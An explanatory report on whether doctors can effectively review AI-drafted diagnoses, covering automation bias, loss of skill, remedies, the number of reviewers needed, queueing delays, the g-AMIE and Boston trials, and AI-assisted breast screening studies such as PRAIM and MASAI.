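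Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to supervising automated systems. They can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the practice they need to take over, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. And if a computer makes decisions because it can consider more factors than a person, the operator can't really check them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

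Ironically, operators therefore need the most training where the automation is most reliable, because they get the least practice there. For example, a young doctor who had approved thousands of AI drafts but diagnosed few patients herself could probably tell when a draft looked normal, but she would have had little practice in working out a diagnosis without one.

The comparison between operators and doctors is imperfect because an operator often has only minutes to prevent an explosion, while many diagnoses can wait until the next day. A doctor can also go back to the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Bainbridge's argument is strongest for doctors who clear long lists of routine results and weakest for a doctor who uses AI for a few puzzling patients a week.

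The main evidence that doctors lose skills comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth and looked less carefully when it was off.

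Critics point out that the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the centres may have changed how they chose which patients to examine without AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the centres carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may simply have been tired. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and found no other study that measured loss of skill directly. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts, or how quickly doctors would regain their skill if they practised without the software.

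Emanuel and his co-authors count this possible loss of skill among the reasons why doctors will become worse at correcting AI, which supports letting AI work alone. A hospital could instead conclude that its doctors should diagnose a share of patients without AI to maintain their skills. That makes sense as long as the law relies on doctors as a safeguard. But if the software really finds more adenomas, the patients examined without it receive a worse examination so that later patients can have a more capable doctor.

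### Which remedies work

The most popular remedy is to have doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's, as Germany requires in lung cancer screening, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their opinion first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who gave their opinion first did 8.9 percentage points worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who considered one after the other.

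The trial by Everett and colleagues, however, had no deliberately inserted errors, so it mostly measured how well doctors used good advice. Reading the case before seeing the AI's answer is supposed to protect against bad advice. But all the doctors in the dermatology trial answered first, and when CORA was wrong they still abandoned 17 of 48 initially correct answers. The case for reading first is stronger where the danger is an error of omission. If a radiologist has already searched the whole image, the absence of a mark can't make her search less carefully, as it apparently did with the British screening readers. Recording her first answer also lets the hospital calculate d and f.

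Another approach is to tell doctors how far to trust a particular result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in general tests and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

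This is one of the few remedies tested in a randomised trial, but the doctors got two kinds of help at once, so it isn't clear which one worked. The warning light is also an AI check of an AI result. If other models can recognise an error well enough to turn on a red light, a hospital could have them stop the draft before any doctor sees it. It would then need the doctor for the errors that all the models miss.

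Software can also withhold a result when its confidence is low, so the doctor has nothing to follow. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed cases. A doctor may take a missing result to mean that nothing is wrong. A clear message that the program couldn't decide might help, but neither that message nor a warning light based on the program's confidence would appear when the program assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

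Explanations of the AI's recommendations don't consistently reduce automation bias, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. For example, doctors accepted CORA's wrong answers because of its citations.

There is little evidence on whether training helps. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models and still followed the planted errors. Since every doctor in the trial had taken the course, we don't know how many errors untrained doctors would have followed. Knowledge of the medical task seems to help more. In the 2023 mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. This supports having specialists review results in their own field, though it wouldn't increase the number of specialists. The AI Act requires manufacturers to help supervisors stay aware of automation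 bias, but the evidence for this kind of training is weaker than the evidence for medical expertise.

For years, airport security software has inserted pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners learn immediately whether they have spotted one. A hospital could measure d in a similar way, by planting errors in AI drafts, provided that its software ensured that none reached a patient. With about 100 planted errors, it could estimate a doctor's d to within roughly ten percentage points. If it planted one error in every 100 drafts, each doctor would have to review 10,000 drafts, so most hospitals would have to measure whole departments instead.

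Planting errors might also keep doctors alert, but it could lead them to overturn more correct results. In the example with 10,000 cases and an AI error rate of 0.5 percent, suppose that planting errors raised d, the share of AI errors the doctor catches, from 60 to 80 percent, and f, the share of correct results she overturns, from 1 to 1.5 percent. Only 10 of the AI's 50 errors would remain, but the doctor would add about 149 of her own, raising the total from about 120 to about 159.

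With an AI this accurate, reducing false overrides matters more than catching additional errors. If d stays at 60 percent, the doctor's review helps only if she overturns fewer than about one correct result in 330. One way to achieve this would be to have a second doctor review every case in which the first wants to change the result, which in the original example is only about 130 cases out of 10,000. The second doctor would need to judge these cases without knowing which answer came from the AI, since otherwise she might side with her colleague.

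## How many diagnoses can clinicians check?

A doctor needs time to review an AI diagnosis even if she changes nothing. A hospital that uses AI on its own X-rays can plan for that time because its scanners produce a fairly predictable number of images. A public chatbot can get any number of requests, and tens of millions of people already ask one about their health every day.

### How many people ask

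According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare in January 2026. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, did so every week. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October, Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else.

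Some people who ask AI about their health want something other than a diagnosis. In a December 2025 OpenAI survey of American adults, 55 percent said they used AI to check or explore symptoms and 48 percent to understand medical terms or instructions, according to Healthcare Dive. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, the reasons people gave for using health chatbots included diagnosis as well as learning about lab results and treatments.

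The use of AI chatbots for health questions is growing quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* reports that 32 percent of American adults in a 2025 survey used chatbots to find health information, twice the share of the year before. In Germany, a quarter of the population consulted AI on medical questions in 2025, up from 9 percent a year earlier, according to a Deloitte survey reported in Junge Welt's *KI als Hausarzt* (2025). A Bitkom survey of 1,145 people in Germany put the share at 45 percent, including 18 percent who rarely ask and 10 percent who ask often.

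None of these surveys counted requests for a diagnosis, but they allow a rough estimate for Germany, which has about 70 million adults. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 people in Germany by the consulting firm EY, 20 percent had used tools like ChatGPT to analyse their own symptoms, according to osna.fm's *One in Four Germans Turn to AI for Health Advice, Study Reveals*. Twenty percent of adults would be 14 million people. If each of them did this only once in six months, they would make about 77,000 requests a day. If instead the 10 percent of adults who often ask chatbots about their health each asked for one diagnosis a week, they would make a million requests a day.

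For comparison, about 440,000 doctors work in Germany, including about 55,000 family doctors in the statutory system. People in Germany see a doctor nearly ten times a year on average, which adds up to roughly 800 million consultations a year, or 2.2 million a day.

### How many doctors the reviews would take

If each review takes three minutes, a doctor can review 140 drafts in seven hours. Three minutes is quick for a case with a full transcript, but possible if the draft is short and the case simple.

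| AI diagnoses a day | Review time a day | Doctors on duty | Doctors employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 hours | 72 | 120 |
| 77,000 | 3,850 hours | 550 | 910 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 hours | 7,100 | 11,900 |
| 40,000,000 | 2,000,000 hours | 286,000 | 474,000 |

The last column is higher because patients also write at weekends and doctors take holidays. It is based on an assumed 220 working days a year for each doctor.

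Germany could find 120 doctors for this work, and probably 910. Checking a million diagnoses a day would take 11,900 doctors who did nothing else, equal to more than a fifth of Germany's family doctors. The bottom row assumes one diagnosis a day for each person who asks ChatGPT about healthcare. Checking those would take more doctors than work in Germany, though these people live all over the world and many of them don't want a diagnosis.

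Reviews can also save doctors time if they replace visits. A visit to a German family doctor lasts about eight minutes, so a three-minute review that replaces one saves about five minutes. If the patient would otherwise have ignored the symptom, the review adds three minutes of work. Reviews therefore save time overall only if more than three in eight replace a visit. The share could well be lower, because a chatbot makes it so easy to ask. Patients whose diagnosis leads to a urine test or a physical examination may also need the visit anyway.

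### Why cases wait even when there are enough doctors

If 72 doctors handled 10,000 cases, they would spend 99 percent of their time reviewing drafts. This works only if a new case arrives just as a doctor finishes the last one. Real patients write at irregular intervals, so a doctor may lose ten minutes waiting and then get six cases at once.

The simplest model of a queue has one doctor, who takes cases in the order they arrive. The cases arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and the reviews vary in length around an average of S minutes. The doctor's utilisation, ρ = λS, is the share of her time that she spends reviewing. A new case has to wait for the cases ahead of it and then for its own review. If n cases are ahead of it on average, the total time T is S × (n + 1). The average number of cases in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by the time each case stays,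 so n = λT. Substituting this gives T = S + ρT, and therefore

T = S ÷ (1 − ρ).

For a three-minute review, the average time until the doctor has finished with a case is as follows.

| Utilisation | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 5 hours |

Raising a doctor's workload from 80 to 95 percent of capacity gets 19 percent more work done but makes patients wait four times as long. Part of the delay comes from variation in review times. If every review took exactly three minutes, the wait before the review would be half as long.

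Averages also don't show how many cases are slow. Vedadi and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. If three-minute reviews of AI diagnoses had the same deadline, a doctor in the model who spent 80 percent of her time reviewing would miss it in 37 percent of cases. To miss it in only 5 percent, she could spend no more than 40 percent of her time reviewing. She would then check 56 cases in seven hours, instead of the 140 she could check by reviewing without pause.

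A large service can make delays much shorter by having many doctors share one queue, since they are unlikely to all be busy while a long line forms. With ten doctors at 95 percent utilisation, the average time falls from an hour to about eight minutes. Random variation would cause little delay in a national service with hundreds of reviewers, unless the service had to split cases into many small queues for different specialists.

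Sharing doesn't help when there is too much work for all the doctors combined. In flu season, 72 doctors might get 11,000 cases a day instead of 10,000. They can review 10,080, so the backlog would grow by 920 cases a day and exceed a full day's work after two weeks. A day's delay wouldn't harm someone with hay fever but could kill the man with a blood clot in his lung, so the service would have to put urgent cases first. Software would probably do the sorting, and if it mistook an urgent case for a minor one, that patient would wait longest for a doctor who might catch the error.

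### More doctors, shorter checks or fewer checks

A service that gets more cases than its doctors can review has three options. Suppose requests double from 10,000 to 20,000 a day.

Doubling the number of doctors who review diagnoses would take another 500 hours a day, enough for about 3,750 ordinary consultations. Unless the reviews replaced that many visits, other patients would get fewer appointments. Germany can't train more doctors quickly, because becoming a specialist takes at least eleven years, and many current doctors will soon retire. Doctolib's *Digital Health Report 2026* (2026) puts the average age of doctors at 54 and says that 37 percent of those in family practice are over 59. Doctolib sells software to medical practices and has an interest in describing the shortage as serious, but the age of the profession is well known.

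The service could instead halve the time for each check to 90 seconds, but this might increase errors. When Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at about twice their normal speed, the share of scans with a major error rose from 10 to 26.6 percent. The effect was large, although the study was small and the radiologists were working at an unfamiliar pace.

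Tiredness seems to matter less than haste. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) asked 40 radiologists to look for fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hanna and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.9 million radiology examinations and found that major errors tended to happen on longer shifts with more examinations. In a trial of more than a million women in English breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had some pairs of readers work through the same images in opposite orders, so that they wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same woman, but this didn't increase the number of cancers found.

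The closest parallel to checking AI drafts comes from pathology. Cytotechnologists look for abnormal cells in cervical smears, and for years they have used imaging systems that select which parts of a slide to examine. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that cytotechnologists were significantly less accurate when they screened more than 100 slides a day with such a system. US federal rules limit them to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. No similar limit exists for AI-drafted diagnoses. If a regulator set one at 100 drafts per doctor per day, 10,000 cases a day would need 100 doctors on duty instead of 72.

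The third option is to check only some of the cases. Whether this is better than rushing depends on how many errors doctors miss when they hurry and how the service selects the cases. Suppose that 400 of the 20,000 drafts are wrong, and that a doctor catches 60 percent of the errors in the drafts she checks when she spends three minutes on each, but only 40 percent when she spends 90 seconds.

| Arrangement | Review time | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
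|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes for every draft | 1,000 hours | 240 | 160 |
| 90 seconds for every draft | 500 hours | 160 | 240 |
| Three minutes for half the drafts, chosen at random | 500 hours | 120 | 280 |
| Three minutes for the half with the highest risk scores, containing 80 percent of the errors | 500 hours | 192 | 208 |

With these numbers, checking every draft in half the time catches more errors than checking a random half of the drafts at full length. This holds as long as the doctor, with half the time, still catches more than half of the errors she would otherwise have caught. If a good risk score selects which drafts to check, checking only half of them catches more. The table leaves out false overrides, which would also favour checking fewer drafts. But German law currently allows only the first two arrangements, and the second only if 90 seconds is enough for a proper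 plausibility check.

### Google's trial of g-AMIE

Shorter checks would be less of a problem if the software prepared cases well enough for doctors to judge them faster. Vedadi and colleagues tested this with g-AMIE, the program that takes the patient's history and leaves the diagnosis for a doctor to approve. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the doctor's screen, and all of them wanted the standard format for medical notes, which separates what the patient reports, measurable findings, the assessment and the plan.

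Actors played patients in 60 invented cases, half of which involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently. Each actor played each of their cases three times, typing once to g-AMIE, once to an early-career family doctor, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients in the United States, often under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give individual advice and had to write a note and a draft message.

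Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 doctors rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
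| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The evaluators found possible advice in a tenth of g-AMIE's chats, but no definite case. In one chat, g-AMIE said it would be helpful if the patient kept a more detailed log of her blood pressure. It is hard to say where advice begins, and three raters who reviewed 1,309 turns of earlier AI dialogues agreed on only 80 percent of them. The early-career doctors broke the rule against giving advice more clearly, and one told a patient that he would order blood work before anyone had approved it.

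g-AMIE also asked about more warning signs, covering 64 percent of those on a list for each case, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40 and 52 percent. A good doctor wouldn't ask about all of them. But a reviewer who works from a transcript can't examine the patient, so it helps her if the questions were thorough.

Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took the doctors about 40 percent less time than a complete consultation by text, which would let the same doctors handle about 67 percent more patients. That increase is smaller than the growth in chatbot use for health information, which doubled in a year in the American survey and nearly tripled in the German one. The time comparison is also biased in g-AMIE's favor, because the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study and typing slows a consultation down. A German family doctor who sees a patient for eight minutes might save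 much less.

The doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than those of the human clinicians, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, seven of the doctors described editing as mentally demanding. They were trying to make one note suit the patient, other doctors and the billing department. Shorter notes and a separate version for billing would each make this somewhat easier.

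The reviewing doctors' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. The same doctors generally improved the human clinicians' diagnoses, which had more room for improvement. This is consistent with other trials, in which reviewers added errors when the AI was already better than they were.

Diagnosis was only part of the doctors' work. Their edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the plans for follow-up, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. According to the researchers, they also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or left out. In one case, it had overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and cited the lack of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. But the independent evaluators thought that in 43 percent of g-AMIE's cases the doctors had not edited the message appropriately. Some of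 this may be ordinary disagreement between doctors, who were not working in a real clinic where they knew which tests and specialists were available.

The doctors could only sign the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Several wanted to call the patient, order a test or send for an ambulance. A service for real patients would need such options, and each phone call would take up some of the time the software saved.

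The human clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the trial doesn't show that g-AMIE is better than they are in practice. It also doesn't show how carefully doctors would review cases under a full workload. The 20 doctors reviewed 180 cases, or nine each on average, while a doctor spending three minutes per case would review 140 in a day. All but one of the researchers worked for Google, which paid for the study. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes the company's continued work on AI under a doctor's authority.

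### AI conversations before real appointments

In a trial at a Boston clinic, Brodeur and colleagues used a related program with 100 real patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI-Dialog vor Hausarzttermin zeigte in Praxisstudie kaum Sicherheitsprobleme* (2026) reports that *The Lancet* published the trial. Seven hospital internists took turns supervising the chats live.

They never had to stop a chat. They made remarks to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because the program had described a past operation as a future one. The results are encouraging, but if 3 percent of conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 100. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean stopping 30,000 of them daily.

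The patients were also at lower risk than average. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the trial excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they knew a doctor was watching. Even so, two people had to drop out because they wanted help with an excluded problem that differed from the complaint recorded for their appointment. Such patients would often use a public chatbot, with no staff to screen them first.

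Eight weeks later, doctors checked the patients' records for the final diagnosis. The program's list had included it in 88 of 98 cases but put it first in only 55. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each list rated the program's about as highly as the treating clinicians'. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective, but the clinicians had the advantage of a physical examination, the patient's records and the transcript of the chat.

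In 16 of the 60 surveys they filled in, the treating clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or its summary. Staff had to email the documents because the program wasn't connected to the clinic's records, and some clinicians disliked preparing for the same patient twice. The missed reading did little harm in Boston, where the clinicians saw each patient themselves and didn't have to approve the AI's list. But it shows how easily a busy clinic skips a review added to its existing work. If the law required approval, the software would have to withhold each result until a doctor approved it. In a clinic with too little time, either results would be delayed or doctors would sign them without reading them.

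In the trial, the program's confidence had no clear relationship with its accuracy. The program became more confident as the conversations went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right. A service that hoped to save time by having clinicians check only some cases would need a better way to choose them than this program's own confidence.

### Good drafts that doctors still checked in full

Doctors may save no time if they check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that drafts reports for people with chronic illnesses such as high blood pressure. Each report explains to the patient what has happened since the last one, why it matters and what to do next. The researchers put the text and matching charts side by side on one page so that a doctor could check each sentence without looking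 for the data elsewhere.

Three doctors reviewed 24 reports drafted by the program. They rated the drafts on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as the reports they wrote themselves, and the average was 4.86. They changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content and found one minor safety concern and no serious one. Their ratings for time and effort saved averaged 4.79, which is no improvement on writing by hand, even though writing such a report usually takes at least 15 minutes.

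Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". In their view, doctors have to check every sentence because they remain liable for it, so more accurate drafts don't reduce their work. They suggest letting doctors approve some sections without checking them in full, and changing the law and insurance to allow it.

Liability is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it, since all three doctors worked under the same conditions. A doctor who faced no liability might also read every sentence to protect her patient. If about one sentence in twelve needs a change and she can't tell in advance which one, she has to read them all. Researchers could test whether liability matters by guaranteeing some doctors that the hospital would cover any claim and seeing whether they read less.

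The result on time is also weak. The researchers asked the three doctors for ratings instead of timing them. One thought the program saved a little time, one saw no difference, and one found it slower. Fourteen of the 24 patients were urgent cases, which deserve a careful check anyway. The program used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and a better one might leave doctors less to correct, though not necessarily less to read.

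Both this pilot and the g-AMIE trial suggest that reading and judging take up much of a doctor's time, and that software mainly saves her the work of asking questions and writing. g-AMIE could save more time because it replaced a whole conversation. Reading an X-ray involves no conversation and consists mostly of looking, so software may save even less time there if the doctor examines the image as carefully as before.

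### Will AI output outgrow human review?

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that human review of AI output must eventually fail in fields where anybody can submit work to be checked, such as patent offices and scientific journals. The workload for reviewers, W, is the number of items V multiplied by the time per item L. Reviewers can do their job properly only as long as

V × L ≤ C,

where C is the time they have available. If the workload grows by a percentage each year, it grows faster and faster. If the organisation adds the same number of reviewers every year, capacity grows in a straight line, so the workload overtakes it sooner or later. This happens at the time t for which

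(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t).

Here g is the annual growth of the workload, s is the reviewers' initial capacity divided by the initial workload, and a is the number of reviewers added each year as a share of the original staff.

For example, a service might start with twice as many doctors as it needs and add a tenth of that starting number every year. If its workload grows by 30 percent a year, the doctors can keep up for just under four years. If the workload doubles every year, as the share of Americans who use chatbots recently did, they can keep up for about 14 months.

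In this model, any single improvement only delays the point at which reviewers can't keep up. At 30 percent annual growth and with no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers would delay it by 2.6 years, and the 40 percent time saving from the g-AMIE trial would delay it by a little under two. Slowing the growth has a larger effect, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains.

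Naito also expects reviewers to become careless before they visibly fall behind. He cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. With less time, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Applications don't pile up in such an office, and its output looks better than before.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether the workload keeps growing by a percentage each year. Use by patients can't grow that way indefinitely. If 32 percent of adults use chatbots for health information, that share can double only once more. After that, growth has to come from more questions per person, which is limited by how many symptoms people have. Devices could change this by producing results without anyone asking a question. A watch that analysed its wearer's heartbeat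 every night would produce 365 results a year, and if a doctor had to approve each one, ten million watches would require ten million reviews a day.

Review capacity could also grow exponentially if better software cut the time per review by a fixed percentage every year. Doctors could then keep up with a workload that grew as fast as capacity. Naito accepts this but doubts that the savings would last, because a reviewer who rarely finds an error saves time mostly by looking less. He also points out that after a doctor confirms a diagnosis, someone still has to arrange the test, prescription or referral, however accurate the AI was.

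Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls how many patients it takes. This is fair for a radiology department, but his conditions seem to fit a public chatbot whose every diagnosis needs a doctor's approval. Errors can be severe, no simple test shows whether a diagnosis is right, a person or company is responsible for mistakes, and anyone can send in symptoms at any time.

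His objections to the alternatives are less convincing in medicine. He rejects using AI to check AI because somebody would then have to verify the checker. But doctors need verifying too, since they also make mistakes, at a rate researchers can measure. He also argues that the total number of serious failures matters, so a falling error rate isn't enough if the volume grows faster. That might be reasonable for a patent office, which could have avoided the bad patents by accepting fewer applications. But people who ask about symptoms are often ill already. A service that diagnoses ten times as many patients with half the error rate makes five times as many mistakes, but its patients may still be better off than without it.

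Naito proposes, as a theoretical remedy, limiting how much work reviewers accept. An office would estimate the effort each submission needs from countable features, such as the number of pages, and make submissions beyond a fixed total wait. With the values he assumes, this typically gains about three years. For a diagnostic service, it would mean a waiting list. Unlike a patent applicant, who can't get a patent elsewhere while waiting, a woman with burning pain when she urinates can close the app and ask a general chatbot, which will answer at once without a doctor.

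## Checking only some cases: the evidence from breast screening

If a service can't check every AI result, its doctors can concentrate on the results most likely to be wrong. This works only if the service has a good way to rank cases by that risk. Researchers have tested selective review most thoroughly in breast screening, with encouraging results, but in all three main studies at least one radiologist still looked at every image.

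### Scores, thresholds and safety nets

The software scores each case by how suspicious it looks. Cases below a lower threshold get less human attention than usual, such as a quicker reading or one reader instead of two, or none at all. Cases above an upper threshold get extra attention, such as a second doctor or a discussion among several. Cases in between get the usual reading.

The doctor first decides without any help, and a safety net then uses the software to check her decision. If she calls an image normal but the software scored it as highly suspicious, an alert reopens her decision and shows her where to look. She can then change her mind or dismiss the alert.

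The lower threshold is the one that saves work. Raising it saves more work, but more cancers are missed. In a hypothetical screening program, 100,000 women have a mammogram and 600 of them have cancer. Two radiologists normally read each image, taking 40 seconds each, but now nobody reads the images below the threshold.

| Share of images below the threshold | Images that radiologists still read | Cancers below the threshold | Radiologists' time saved |
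|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60,000 | 4 | 890 hours |
| 60% | 40,000 | 12 | 1,330 hours |
| 80% | 20,000 | 40 | 1,780 hours |

At the lowest setting, the programme saves about 220 hours for each cancer in the images that no radiologist reads. Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 percent saves another 440 hours but adds eight such cancers, or one for every 56 hours saved. The next increase adds one for every 16 hours. The best threshold depends on what the radiologists would do with the time. If they could find more than one extra cancer in 56 hours by rereading the most suspicious images, 60 percent is better than 40 percent.

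The programme could have one radiologist read the low-scoring images instead of leaving them unread. If she finds two thirds of the cancers among them, the 60 percent setting misses 4 cancers instead of 12, but it saves only half as much time.

### Why breast screening is a good test

Screening programmes produce huge numbers of nearly identical images, and very few show cancer. One Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, covers 129,385 examinations at one hospital. Screening found 739 cancers, and another 208 were found between screenings. A program that could safely set aside half of these images would save a lot of work.

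Researchers also learn which women had cancer, and such confirmation is rare in medicine. Further tests, including a biopsy where necessary, settle most suspicious findings within weeks. If a woman was given the all-clear, her next screening, or a cancer diagnosis before then, shows whether it was right. In the Norwegian study, researchers counted an image with a high score as free of cancer only if the woman's next two screenings were also clear.

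Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screenings an interval cancer. Some interval cancers grow quickly after a normal mammogram, so they don't always mean that someone misread the images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31 percent of the women. For the others, a more careful check would probably have made no difference.

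Finally, double reading gives researchers a demanding standard for AI, because they compare it with two doctors. In Germany, section 16 of G-BA's *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026) requires two doctors to read each woman's images separately, without knowing each other's result. If they disagree, they and the doctor in charge of the programme make the final assessment at a consensus conference.

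Under the directive, each doctor must also normally read the images of at least 5,000 women and assess a set of test cases every year. A doctor who does very badly on the test twice loses her permission to read images. Every six months, each doctor learns her rates of false alarms and missed cancers. A doctor who approves a chatbot's diagnoses gets no such feedback, although it would show whether her checks do any good.

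Section 16 requires two doctors, so AI can assist them or act as an additional reader but can't replace either of them. The workload may soon grow. G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft prepared for a vote on 15 October, would lower the starting age for screening from 50 to 45, beginning in August 2027 at the earliest. The draft doesn't change the two-doctor rule.

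### Two radiologists look at every image

PRAIM, the largest of the three studies, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in the German programme (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 57 percent of the examinations as normal and had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. Two radiologists read every image, and each could choose case by case whether to use the AI. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

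After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). They called back about the same share of women in both groups for further tests.

The safety net probably explains much of the difference. It showed radiologists an alert in 2,233 examinations, and they changed their assessment in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody knew at the time how many of the 1,156 dismissed alerts were also correct, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

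The study didn't assign women to the groups at random, and the radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some liked to go through the normal images quickly with the AI and then switch to their old software for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this, and their result held up in several checks, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed the adjustment. Vara, which makes the AI software, was also involved in the study.

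The other weakness is that more than half of the extra cancers the AI helped to find were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some women may therefore have had treatment they didn't need.

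A smaller German study used AI as an extra check and kept both human readings. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read the images of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Cases that scored 10 went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had called them normal.

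The researchers could then work out what other combinations of readers would have found.

| Readers | Cancers found, out of 115 | Cases for the consensus conference | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, on average | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | about 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

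With the third reader, screening found ten more cancers, but 861 more cases went to the conference and 149 more women were called back. The last row shows 115 out of 115 because the study counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers had found. Any that all three missed would appear later as interval cancers.

One radiologist with AI would have found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, but the difference could be due to chance, and some of the cancers would have been different. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 cancers the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. With so few cases this may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to count missed cancers by type before replacing a radiologist with AI, because the AI could find more cancers overall while missing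 more of the dangerous ones.

Lehnen and colleagues also tested a different cutoff on the same data, adding some cases with a score of 9 and dropping some low-risk cases with a score of 10. With this cutoff, the AI would have found 107 cancers instead of 102 but sent 536 more cases to the conference, more than 100 for each additional cancer. Even this result is probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing which cancers the AI had missed.

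### One radiologist looks at every image

The Swedish MASAI trial is the best evidence for reducing the number of readers, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

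Radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do but still read every woman's images, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women. A 44 percent reduction leaves 112, enough to read every woman's images once and about 12 women's images a second time. If a radiologist must read every woman's images at least once, AI can save at most half of the readings.

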